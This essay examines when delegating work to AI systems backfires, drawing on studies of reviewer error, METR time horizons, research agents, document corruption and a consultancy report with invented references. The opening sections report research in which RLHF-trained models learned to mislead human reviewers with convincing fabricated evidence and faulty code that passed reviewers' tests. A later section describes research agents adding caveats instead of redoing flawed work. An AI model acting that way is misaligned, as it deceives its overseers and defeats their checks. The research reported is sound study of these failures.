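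In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF changes how often reviewers catch errors. They used two small open models. One answered questions about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. 35 experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The other model wrote programs, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

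The team trained the first model with two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of arguments on this task, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because the students in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The catch rates below are for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

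| Task and reward | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of this task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Training raised reviewers' approval of the models' output by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how often the output was correct. A reviewer guessing at random between the two options would catch half of the wrong answers. After training, reviewers caught fewer than half because the arguments led them away from the right option.

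The drop came with a change in the errors, not a fall in reviewers' effort. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence in them was more convincing. The faulty programs became harder to read and could pass every test that a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58% for the original model's, yet only the trained model's program got past the reviewer.

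Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF does this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded. When they gave the full text to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

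In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result to missing text, but their tests don't quite show that. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the choice of model or the reasoning step must also have mattered. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human reviews. The programming set-up also cut off about a third of the problems, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

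The original team replies in the same post that many companies also train on shortened text, and that it deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real reviewers rarely have time to check a long document. That is a reasonable situation to study, but the paper had presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction, so readers could not judge how far the results would carry over.

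A narrower result still holds for models that can't do the task. A model that sees only the start of a story can't become much more accurate, so training can improve little except how its answers sound. The same may be true of any task that is still beyond a model, including many outside the frontier. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, and those models became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often.

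The catch rates from before RLHF, which don't depend on the disputed training, ranged from 53% to 70%. That is below the 75% the person in the worked example needs to break even. Three minutes is not enough to read a 5,000-token passage carefully, so reviewers with more time would presumably have caught more.

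## Handing whole jobs to AI agents

The consultants in the BCG experiment could read GPT-4's choice of brand before they wrote about it. An AI agent plans a series of actions and carries them out with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and its user often sees only the finished job. An agent advising Kleding might choose the wrong brand early on, then budget a campaign for it, draft a schedule and make the slides. Even if it did all the later steps well, the chief executive would receive a thorough plan for the wrong brand.

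### One weak step in ten

Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. The agent gets nine of the steps right 98% of the time and the other one right 40% of the time. If mistakes on different steps are unrelated, the chance that it completes the job correctly is

0.98⁹ × 0.40 = 0.33.

Now suppose the person delegating the job is right 85% of the time on every step. If she does the weak step herself and leaves the rest to the agent, the chance of getting every step right rises to 0.98⁹ × 0.85 = 0.71. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the work.

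| Division of the work | Chance that the job succeeds |
|---|---|
| Agent does all ten steps | 33% |
| Person keeps the weak step | 71% |
| Person keeps one of the other nine | 29% |
| Person keeps one step chosen at random | 33% |
| Person does all ten steps | 20% |

The agent does the whole job better than she does, so the job is inside the frontier for her even though one of its steps is outside. A manager who compares only finished jobs would sensibly choose the agent and might never discover that dividing the job between her and the agent doubles the success rate.

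Keeping a step for herself helps only if she knows which one to keep. If she picks at random, she gains nothing, because nine times in ten she takes over a step that the agent does better. Improving the agent's nine strong steps doesn't help much either, since even perfect scores on them would raise its success rate only to 40%.

The agent's average accuracy also makes it look more reliable than it is. It gets 92.2% of steps right on average, so it would complete 44% of ten-step jobs if every step were equally reliable. The actual rate is 11 points lower because the mistakes are concentrated in one step that every job includes.

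These results don't depend much on the assumption that mistakes are unrelated. No matter how the mistakes cluster, the agent's chance of completing the job alone is between 22% and 40%. If she does the weak step herself, the chance is between 67% and 85%.

The assumption that any mistake ruins the job matters more, because an agent can fix a mistake that a later step exposes, as often happens when code crashes. If the person finds a mistake only at the end, she has to redo everything that depended on it, so an error in the second step can waste far more work than one in the tenth.

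### Half the time and four times in five

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the time horizons of AI agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate. Length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. When an agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the expert.

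In a March analysis, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon on the same suite of about 230 tasks was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. (This is inferred from METR's noise-adjusted figure of 1 hour 16 minutes, which METR says is 9% higher than the original.) The model could therefore do half of the tasks that take an expert about 12 hours, but it could do four in five only when the tasks took an expert a little over an hour.

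The previous model, Opus 4.5, had a similar gap on METR's older task suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its time horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%.

Even an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs. METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes on them are serious and hard to spot. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to 98% gives a horizon of about one minute. That estimate is unreliable because the curve fits very short tasks badly, and METR says it would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon.

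The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had published. METR derives both horizons from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, the gap would shrink from about tenfold to a little over threefold, which would still be a large difference to anyone deciding what to delegate.

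A 50% success rate can also combine tasks the agent always completes with tasks it always fails. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Running the agent again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

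Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Shortening a job within that range would therefore do little to make it safer to delegate.

The type of work also matters. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that come with full instructions and that a program can grade. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require reading and operating a computer screen. An agent could therefore write a data-processing script that takes a programmer hours, then fail to upload the results through an unfamiliar website.

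### Research that failed on judgement

METR's scores show whether an agent finished a task, but usually not which part it failed at. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) follows agents through two entire research projects to identify where they fail.

They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the kind it was designed for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each project, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the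 conference, and the original authors graded the result.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments, although the team had to patch one bug in the software that ran them and later asked for a more readable rewrite. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but abandoned the most promising ones after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. In the persona project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget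 unspent.

A reader needed no expertise to see that both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review. The weak evidence was harder to spot, but the original authors were well placed to see it because they had spent months on the same questions.

Yet AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to send their drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance. It listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents added caveats to their findings instead of redoing the work. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. A person who read the critical reviews could have stopped the project days earlier. But it is unclear how much to trust such a reviewer in general,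 because one that rejected every paper would have had the same record on these two papers.

Specialists were partly wrong about where the agents would fail. Before the experiment, the team surveyed twelve of its collaborators. Their median estimate of the chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%, mostly because they doubted the agents' creativity and judgement. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering also expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents turned out to do the engineering well, so someone who acted on that forecast would have done it themselves instead of delegating it.

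Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain the result. A bigger limitation is that no human researcher was given six days to do the same work. The task was outside the frontier compared with what the authors achieved in months, but we don't know how a good researcher would have done in a week.

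Later results from METR also suggest that judgement is the weak step. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Damage over many edits

A long job can also go wrong through repeated small tasks, none of which looks risky. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

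Most edits have no single correct result, so the team used pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, it recovers the original ledger. Each test ran ten pairs in a row, or 20 edits, each in a fresh session. A program written for each field then scored how closely the document matched the original, from 0 to 100.

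| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

The three best models lost an average of 25% by the end, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty, so a user could have learned little from a quick trial about which to trust with a long job.

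With Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved the document, but in most other fields most models seriously damaged it. Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for delegated work in a field if it scored at least 98 after 20 edits, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

The mistakes were few but severe, which makes them hard to find by reading a sample of the document. Laban and colleagues also say the mistakes compound, though the average damage slowed over time. If Claude Opus 4.6 had kept losing 5.8% of what remained with every pair of edits, it would have ended at 55 instead of 73. The damage may have slowed because some documents were damaged early while others stayed nearly intact, which would be another sign of jaggedness.

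Laban and colleagues let four GPT models read and write files and run code, and the models' final scores were 6 points lower on average than without these tools. The researchers say that their agent software was basic, so a better-designed agent might do less damage.

The scoring gives more weight to important details, so a loss of 25 points doesn't mean that a quarter of the lines were wrong. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe, for example, can lower the score by many points. Nobody reviewed the documents between edits, as a careful user might. The most important missing comparison is again with people. An accountant who split and merged a ledger ten times would make mistakes too. Without knowing how many mistakes people make, we can't say which of the 52 fields are outside the frontier.

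### A consultancy report with invented references

The best-documented case here from paid professional work is a Deloitte report for the Australian government. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the firm for about A$440,000 to review the IT system that automatically penalizes jobseekers who break benefit rules. The report came out in July 2025.

Deloitte's report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Neither Deloitte's review nor DEWR's removed these errors before publication. Christopher Rudge identified them as AI hallucinations, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000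 report aided by AI* (2025). DEWR later released correspondence containing a press enquiry that passed on a welfare academic's concerns, including concerns about the report's references to works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford.

The *Australian Financial Review* reported the suspicions on 22 August. On 3 October, the department published a corrected version that removed more than a dozen of the false references and footnotes. The new version also disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a set of tools based on GPT-4o, according to BusinessNow.mt. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and on 14 October Deloitte (2025) sent the department a written apology. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that another corrected version replaced the report in February 2026.

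In August, outsiders could only infer from the false references that Deloitte had used AI, but by October the firm had admitted using GPT-4o. By far the most likely explanation is that GPT-4o invented the references, because language models are known for producing convincing references to works that don't exist. Some news reports treat this as settled, although the admission alone doesn't prove it. It is also unclear from the disclosure how much of the job Deloitte handed to AI. The firm may have delegated whole chapters or only the search for supporting sources.

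Anyone can look up a book or a court judgment in a few minutes, but the reviewers apparently checked none of these references, or too few. A neatly formatted footnote gives a reader little reason to check it. The mistake in the brand question was harder to find, because a reviewer had to redo part of the analysis.

The case shows that invented references can pass through a large firm and a government department, but not how often this happens. Nobody has counted the AI-assisted consultancy reports that contain no such errors, or those whose errors no one has found. Public cases also probably overrepresent false references, because an outsider can disprove one without seeing the client's data. If an agent had misread the department's records and based a recommendation on the mistake, an academic reading the published report would have been much less likely to notice.

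## What helps people delegate the right tasks

AI does less harm outside the frontier when people rely on it less there, catch more of its errors, or know better where it fails. Some remedies do more harm than good because they also make people rely less on AI for tasks it does well. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone and adopts the AI's answer on 40% of tasks both inside and outside the frontier, while the AI is right 90% of the time inside it and 50% outside. Relying on the AI lowers her accuracy by 12 percentage points on outside tasks and raises it by 4 on inside ones. Halving her reliance everywhere would recover 6 points outside and lose 2 inside, so it would raise her overall accuracy only if more than a quarter of her tasks were outside. If she could tell the tasks apart, she could do every outside task herself and delegate every inside one, which would recover all 12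 points outside and add another 6 inside.

Training can affect how much people rely on AI, how often they catch its errors and how well they know where it fails. Making people pause, or answer before they see the AI's answer, mainly lowers their reliance on it and may help them catch errors. People can learn how reliable the AI is on the task at hand from the confidence it displays, whether it declines to answer, predictions of whether it will succeed, and tests of it on past work.

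### Training people to use AI

Training in prompting is easy to provide, but consultants who saw BCG's prompting overview named the right brand less often than those who had the tool without the overview. Training people to evaluate AI output critically may help more, but it doesn't remove the problem. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had this training, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the loss might have been larger without the training.

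Feedback looks more promising. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, payment and immediate feedback together roughly doubled how often people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers. A course could copy this by having staff accept or reject AI answers to old cases, then showing them the correct answers. The cases should include some that the AI got wrong, because seeing only its successes could lead staff to rely on it more for every task.

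### Answering first or pausing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

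The table shows how often the 199 participants removed the right ingredient. The last row can be calculated from the other two, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

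When the AI was wrong, the extra step recovered 19 of the 41 points of accuracy that people had lost. When the AI was right, the step seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points. At those rates, it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy slightly, so it would make sense only where wrong answers do much more harm than right ones do good. The three versions of the step didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a short wait.

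A later experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), used advice from GPT-4o, half of it right and half wrong. All 397 participants answered alone before they saw the advice. On logic questions from the American law-school admission test, they switched to advice that differed from their own answer at these rates:

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
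| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With an argument but no stated answer | 58% | 37% |

Answering first is not enough, since people who had done so still followed plain wrong advice more than half the time. The reminder was the only version that significantly improved the ratio of good switches to bad ones (p = 0.04), but the researchers made twelve such comparisons across two tasks, so one such result could easily be due to chance. No version significantly changed people's final accuracy, and the researchers expect users to learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

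Questions about the AI's approach might help more than a general warning. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if group. The abstract says this prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the study did not show a significant improvement over no prompt. Participants also rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a firm that chose by user ratings would have picked the less effective prompt.

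Supplying sources can also help people catch more wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, while explanations increased reliance on both. Yet physicians in an earlier study gave up right answers far more often when wrong advice came with a citation. A source probably helps people who open it and misleads those who treat its presence as a sign of quality.

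### Showing how sure the model is

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but readers may not be able to tell from its prose when those probabilities are low. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of whether the model was right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' explanations rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

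Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual confidence. People's estimates followed the wording. To simulate an honest model, the researchers kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's confidence. People were better at judging which of those answers were right.

Participants' own answers did not improve. Most participants were worse at answering the questions than the models, and when they overruled a model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if someone can do the task better. The BCG consultants could have done better than GPT-4 on the brand question, but it is unknown whether GPT-4's confidence was low on it.

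How the AI's uncertainty is presented also matters. In the meal experiment, a message giving the AI's percentage confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference. Highlighting uncertain words in GPT-4o's advice made people switch to wrong answers less often, but apparently to right ones less often too. It also left them more confident after bad decisions than after good ones. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, seeing the AI's local reliability is most valuable when the AI is almost good enough to use everywhere, assuming people see that reliability accurately and act on it.

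### Letting the model decline

When a model declines tasks it is unsure about, the user has less to decide about what to delegate. Suppose an AI would get 70 of 100 tasks right, and it declines 30, of which it would have got 18 wrong and 12 right. A person who is right 80% of the time does those 30 and gets 24 right. With the AI's 58 right answers, that makes 82, compared with 70 for the AI alone and 80 for the person alone. If the AI declined 30 tasks at random, the total would be only 73. The drawback is that the person has to do 12 tasks the AI would have got right.

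*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this rule. Its 1,886 questions required specialist knowledge, fact-finding, careful reading of long texts or spotting deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each one 20 times. The researchers then used confidence ratings to choose between the human and AI answers. In most versions, they turned to people only when the model was unsure.

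On the 952 test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78%. The rules tested achieved little of that possible gain because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The study also had almost no chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points, and reporting the best of several rules slightly overstates the benefit.

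Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people on the questions where the model was least sure. One showed people the model's two likeliest answers with short explanations. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, which beat the model's own 37.7% by less than one question out of 122. People mostly learned to accept good answers rather than catch bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance.

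The other method split each question into about nine parts and gave people the parts on which the model was unsure, a fifth of the total. Results varied widely between small groups of questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on long reading passages, but people received only 0.5% of those parts, so they can hardly have caused the gain. Accuracy fell by nearly 42 points on graduate-level science and didn't change on deception. The deception questions were about whether the AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the model split them into parts about the conversation's subject, such as gardening advice, and left out the AI's behavior.

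The participants were not experts, and the model outperformed them on nearly every set of questions, so the results are weak evidence about specialists who are better than the AI at the task. But they show that a model's confidence can be an unreliable basis for deciding when it should hand a task to a person.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

A user could compare what a task requires with what the model has managed before, instead of asking the model how sure it is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). It rates a task on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the task is and how much there is to do.

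A language model assigns the ratings, using written descriptions and examples of each level. The researchers rated 16,108 questions this way and ran 15 models on them to find the level each model could handle on every scale. In a simplified example with four scales, a model meets a task's demands on three, but the task needs level 4 on the remaining scale and the model reaches only 2, so the method predicts failure. For real predictions, a small statistical model learns how the 18 ratings relate to success.

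Zhou and colleagues report that their method predicted AI performance better than methods that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on new kinds of task. Someone deciding whether to delegate an unfamiliar task needs such predictions. By February 2026, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) had built on the method to measure how models tend to behave as well as what they can do. The original study was published in *Nature* on 1 April, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

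The predictions cover only the AI's performance, so a user still needs to know how well she does the task without AI to decide who should do it. The researchers also tested the predictions on benchmark questions, not on people's decisions to delegate. The method might well have missed the difficulty of the BCG brand question. If the language model that rates a task overlooks the clue in the interviews, as GPT-4 did, it will rate the task as easier than it is.

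### Testing AI on past work

A team can measure local reliability more directly by testing the AI on old tasks whose right answers the team already knows. The test should use the same prompt, files and software as the real work, and include awkward cases as well as typical ones. Unpublished cases are better, because the model may have seen published answers in training.

A small test can reveal a large failure but can't prove high reliability. If the AI gets 12 of 20 old cases right, a 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 39% to 78%, which is enough evidence for a team whose own accuracy is 85% to keep the task. If the AI gets all 20 right, it could still be wrong on about 14% of such tasks. Most of the effort goes into finding cases and marking the answers. This takes little time for work that a team repeats every month, but a lot for a one-off strategic decision, which may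 have no comparable past cases.

### Evidence from outside the frontier

Of these remedies, only BCG's prompting overview was tested on a task that was outside the frontier as a whole, and it did not help. The meal and law-test experiments come closest to such a test because they reported the AI's wrong answers separately. The meal task as a whole was inside the frontier, since the AI was right 75% of the time and people alone were right 42% of the time. But participants couldn't tell which suggestions were wrong, much as the consultants couldn't tell that GPT-4 had failed on the brand question.

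In studies that allow the comparison, the remedies usually don't bring people back to the accuracy they have without AI. When the AI was wrong, people who had to answer first, wait or click before seeing its answer were right on 27% of meals, against 49% for people without AI. With payment and feedback, people solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles fell short by a similar amount. In the study by Xu and colleagues, showing two answers didn't lower accuracy where the model was wrong, but accuracy there was already low without AI. Nobody in the study by Ghosh and colleagues did the writing tasks without AI, so the results can't show whether any prompt brought people back to their baseline. When a team knows a task is outside the frontier, the best-supported advice is still to make the judgement themselves, without looking at the AI's answer first.

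### How a team might divide a report

Suppose a small team writes market reports for retailers and wants to know which steps to delegate. It takes 20 old reports with known answers, splits each into five steps and runs the AI on every step. To get an unaided baseline, team members redo steps from reports they didn't write. A colleague adds known errors to AI output and counts how many the reviewers find. The numbers below are illustrative, and the "AI with review" column uses the earlier formula a + (1 − a)kh.

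| Step | Team alone | AI alone | Errors caught | AI with review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the sales data | 90% | 95% | 60% | 98% | Delegate |
| Summarize the interviews | 90% | 75% | 20% | 80% | Keep |
| Find supporting sources | 95% | 70% | 90% | 96% | Delegate, check every source |
| Choose the recommendation | 85% | 40% | 30% | 55% | Keep |
| Draft the text | 90% | 95% | 70% | 98% | Delegate |

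If mistakes on different steps are unrelated, the team gets a whole report right 59% of the time when it does every step itself, 40% when it delegates everything and reviews it, and 70% when it divides the steps as in the table.

Finding sources is outside the frontier, but the team can delegate it because anyone can quickly look up a reference. The gain in accuracy is tiny, so the main benefit is the time saved. That benefit disappears if reviewers skip the check. For the interview summaries, though, reviewers would have to catch two-thirds of the errors just to break even, which would mean rereading most of the interviews and so doing most of the work themselves.

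The person responsible for the recommendation writes it down, with her reasons, before reading anything the AI has written about it. She then gives it to the AI to draft the text. Twenty old reports are enough to justify keeping the recommendation with a person, because the AI got only 8 of the 20 right, and even an optimistic estimate of its accuracy from that result is about 61%. They are not enough to show that the AI cleans data better than the team does, since 19 right out of 20 is hardly different from 18. Delegating data cleaning is still justified because it saves time without an obvious loss.

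Someone also has to check the finished report against the client's original question, because none of the five steps covers this. When the team changes the model, the prompt or the software, it should rerun the old reports before trusting the table.

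## Whether the cost shrinks as models improve

Each new model does some tasks that earlier ones got wrong, so the harm from delegating outside the frontier might be expected to shrink every year. Whether it does depends partly on how people respond. Averaged over all of a person's tasks, the cost is the product of three factors:

cost = share of tasks outside the frontier × share of those that people delegate × average loss on each one they delegate.

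The loss is the drop in accuracy from the unaided baseline that remains after the person corrects the errors she catches. Better models reduce the share of tasks outside the frontier. But they may also lead people to delegate more of those tasks, and to lose more accuracy on them by checking the results less.

Suppose 20% of a person's tasks are outside the frontier, she delegates 40% of those, and she loses 50 percentage points of accuracy on each. Her cost per task is

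0.20 × 0.40 × 50 = 4.0 points.

Some years later, better models have reduced the outside share to 5%, but she now delegates 90% of those tasks and loses 80 points on each:

0.05 × 0.90 × 80 = 3.6 points.

The share of tasks outside the frontier is a quarter of what it was, but the overall loss from delegation has fallen by only a tenth. These numbers are illustrative, and the 80-point loss in accuracy is extreme. If a user is right on 90% of these tasks alone and the AI is right on 10%, delegating lowers her accuracy by 50 points when she catches 37% of the AI's errors, and by 80 points only when she catches none.

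Meanwhile, her gains on inside tasks grow. If she delegates those tasks at the same rates and gains 10 points on each one she delegates, AI at first adds an average of 0.80 × 0.40 × 10 = 3.2 points per task, less than the 4.0 she loses on outside tasks. Later it adds 0.95 × 0.90 × 10 = 8.6 points, while she loses 3.6. She then has good reason to use AI, even though it does almost as much harm outside the frontier as before.

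The loss in accuracy is also limited by the share of tasks outside the frontier. Even if a user delegates every task outside the frontier and loses 100 points on each, her overall accuracy falls by 5 points when those tasks are 5% of her work, and by 1 point when they are 1%. If models keep improving on a fixed set of tasks, this loss must eventually shrink, whatever people do.

The ceiling doesn't apply to the money or health that people lose through errors, because people may give better models more important work. In the example, the whole reduction in cost would disappear if each mistake cost 11% more.

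In the BCG experiment, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer the brand question correctly. That figure combines how often they relied on the AI with how much accuracy they lost when they did. If one in ten of a consultant's tasks were like that question, these tasks would lower the consultant's average accuracy by 1.9 points.

### Tasks that move inside the frontier

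There is strong evidence, at least from tests, that the share of tasks outside the frontier is shrinking. Margondai and colleagues trace scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In late 2023, experts with doctorates got 65% right and the best model got 39%. Within about a year, leading models had overtaken the experts. An expert who delegated these questions throughout that period would at first have lost accuracy and later gained it.

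OpenAI's GDPval test is closer to ordinary work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations. Professionals also graded the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. Margondai and colleagues report that the graders rated the best 2025 model's work as at least as good as the human expert's in just under half of the tasks, and that performance had roughly tripled since the 2024 models.

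That rating is close to the definition of an inside task, so GDPval gives a rough estimate that a little over half of tasks are outside the frontier for experienced professionals using a 2025 model. The estimate is rough because the graders often disagreed and because one comparison can't show whether the model or the professional would usually do a task better. OpenAI also uses GDPval to test its own products. The outside share is probably lower for the models of late 2026, and would be lower still for people with less experience.

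The most direct check on the BCG result would be to give the brand question to a newer model. When the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard looked back at the study in 2026, it didn't mention anyone trying this. A correct answer would be hard to interpret, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the task in an online appendix that a newer model may have seen in training.

It would also show only that one case had moved inside the frontier. Repeating the original team's search for a suitable case would be more informative. If BCG's partners needed months to find a case that a 2026 model gets wrong, only a small share of this kind of work would probably lie outside it.

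Task horizons suggest that longer jobs are moving inside the frontier too. Margondai and colleagues cite METR's finding that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Recent models also suggest faster growth. Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and had a horizon about five times as long, whereas doubling every seven months would have made it less than twice as long. METR revised its tasks in between, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, so the real increase may have been smaller.

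How much a longer horizon reduces failures depends on which jobs people delegate. Margondai and colleagues also cite an analysis by Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a job. Under that model, as the 50% horizon rises from one hour to two, four and eight, the failure rate on one-hour jobs falls from 50% to 29%, 16% and 8%. For a person who gets 85% of such jobs right alone, they would move inside the frontier when the horizon passes about 4 hours 15 minutes.

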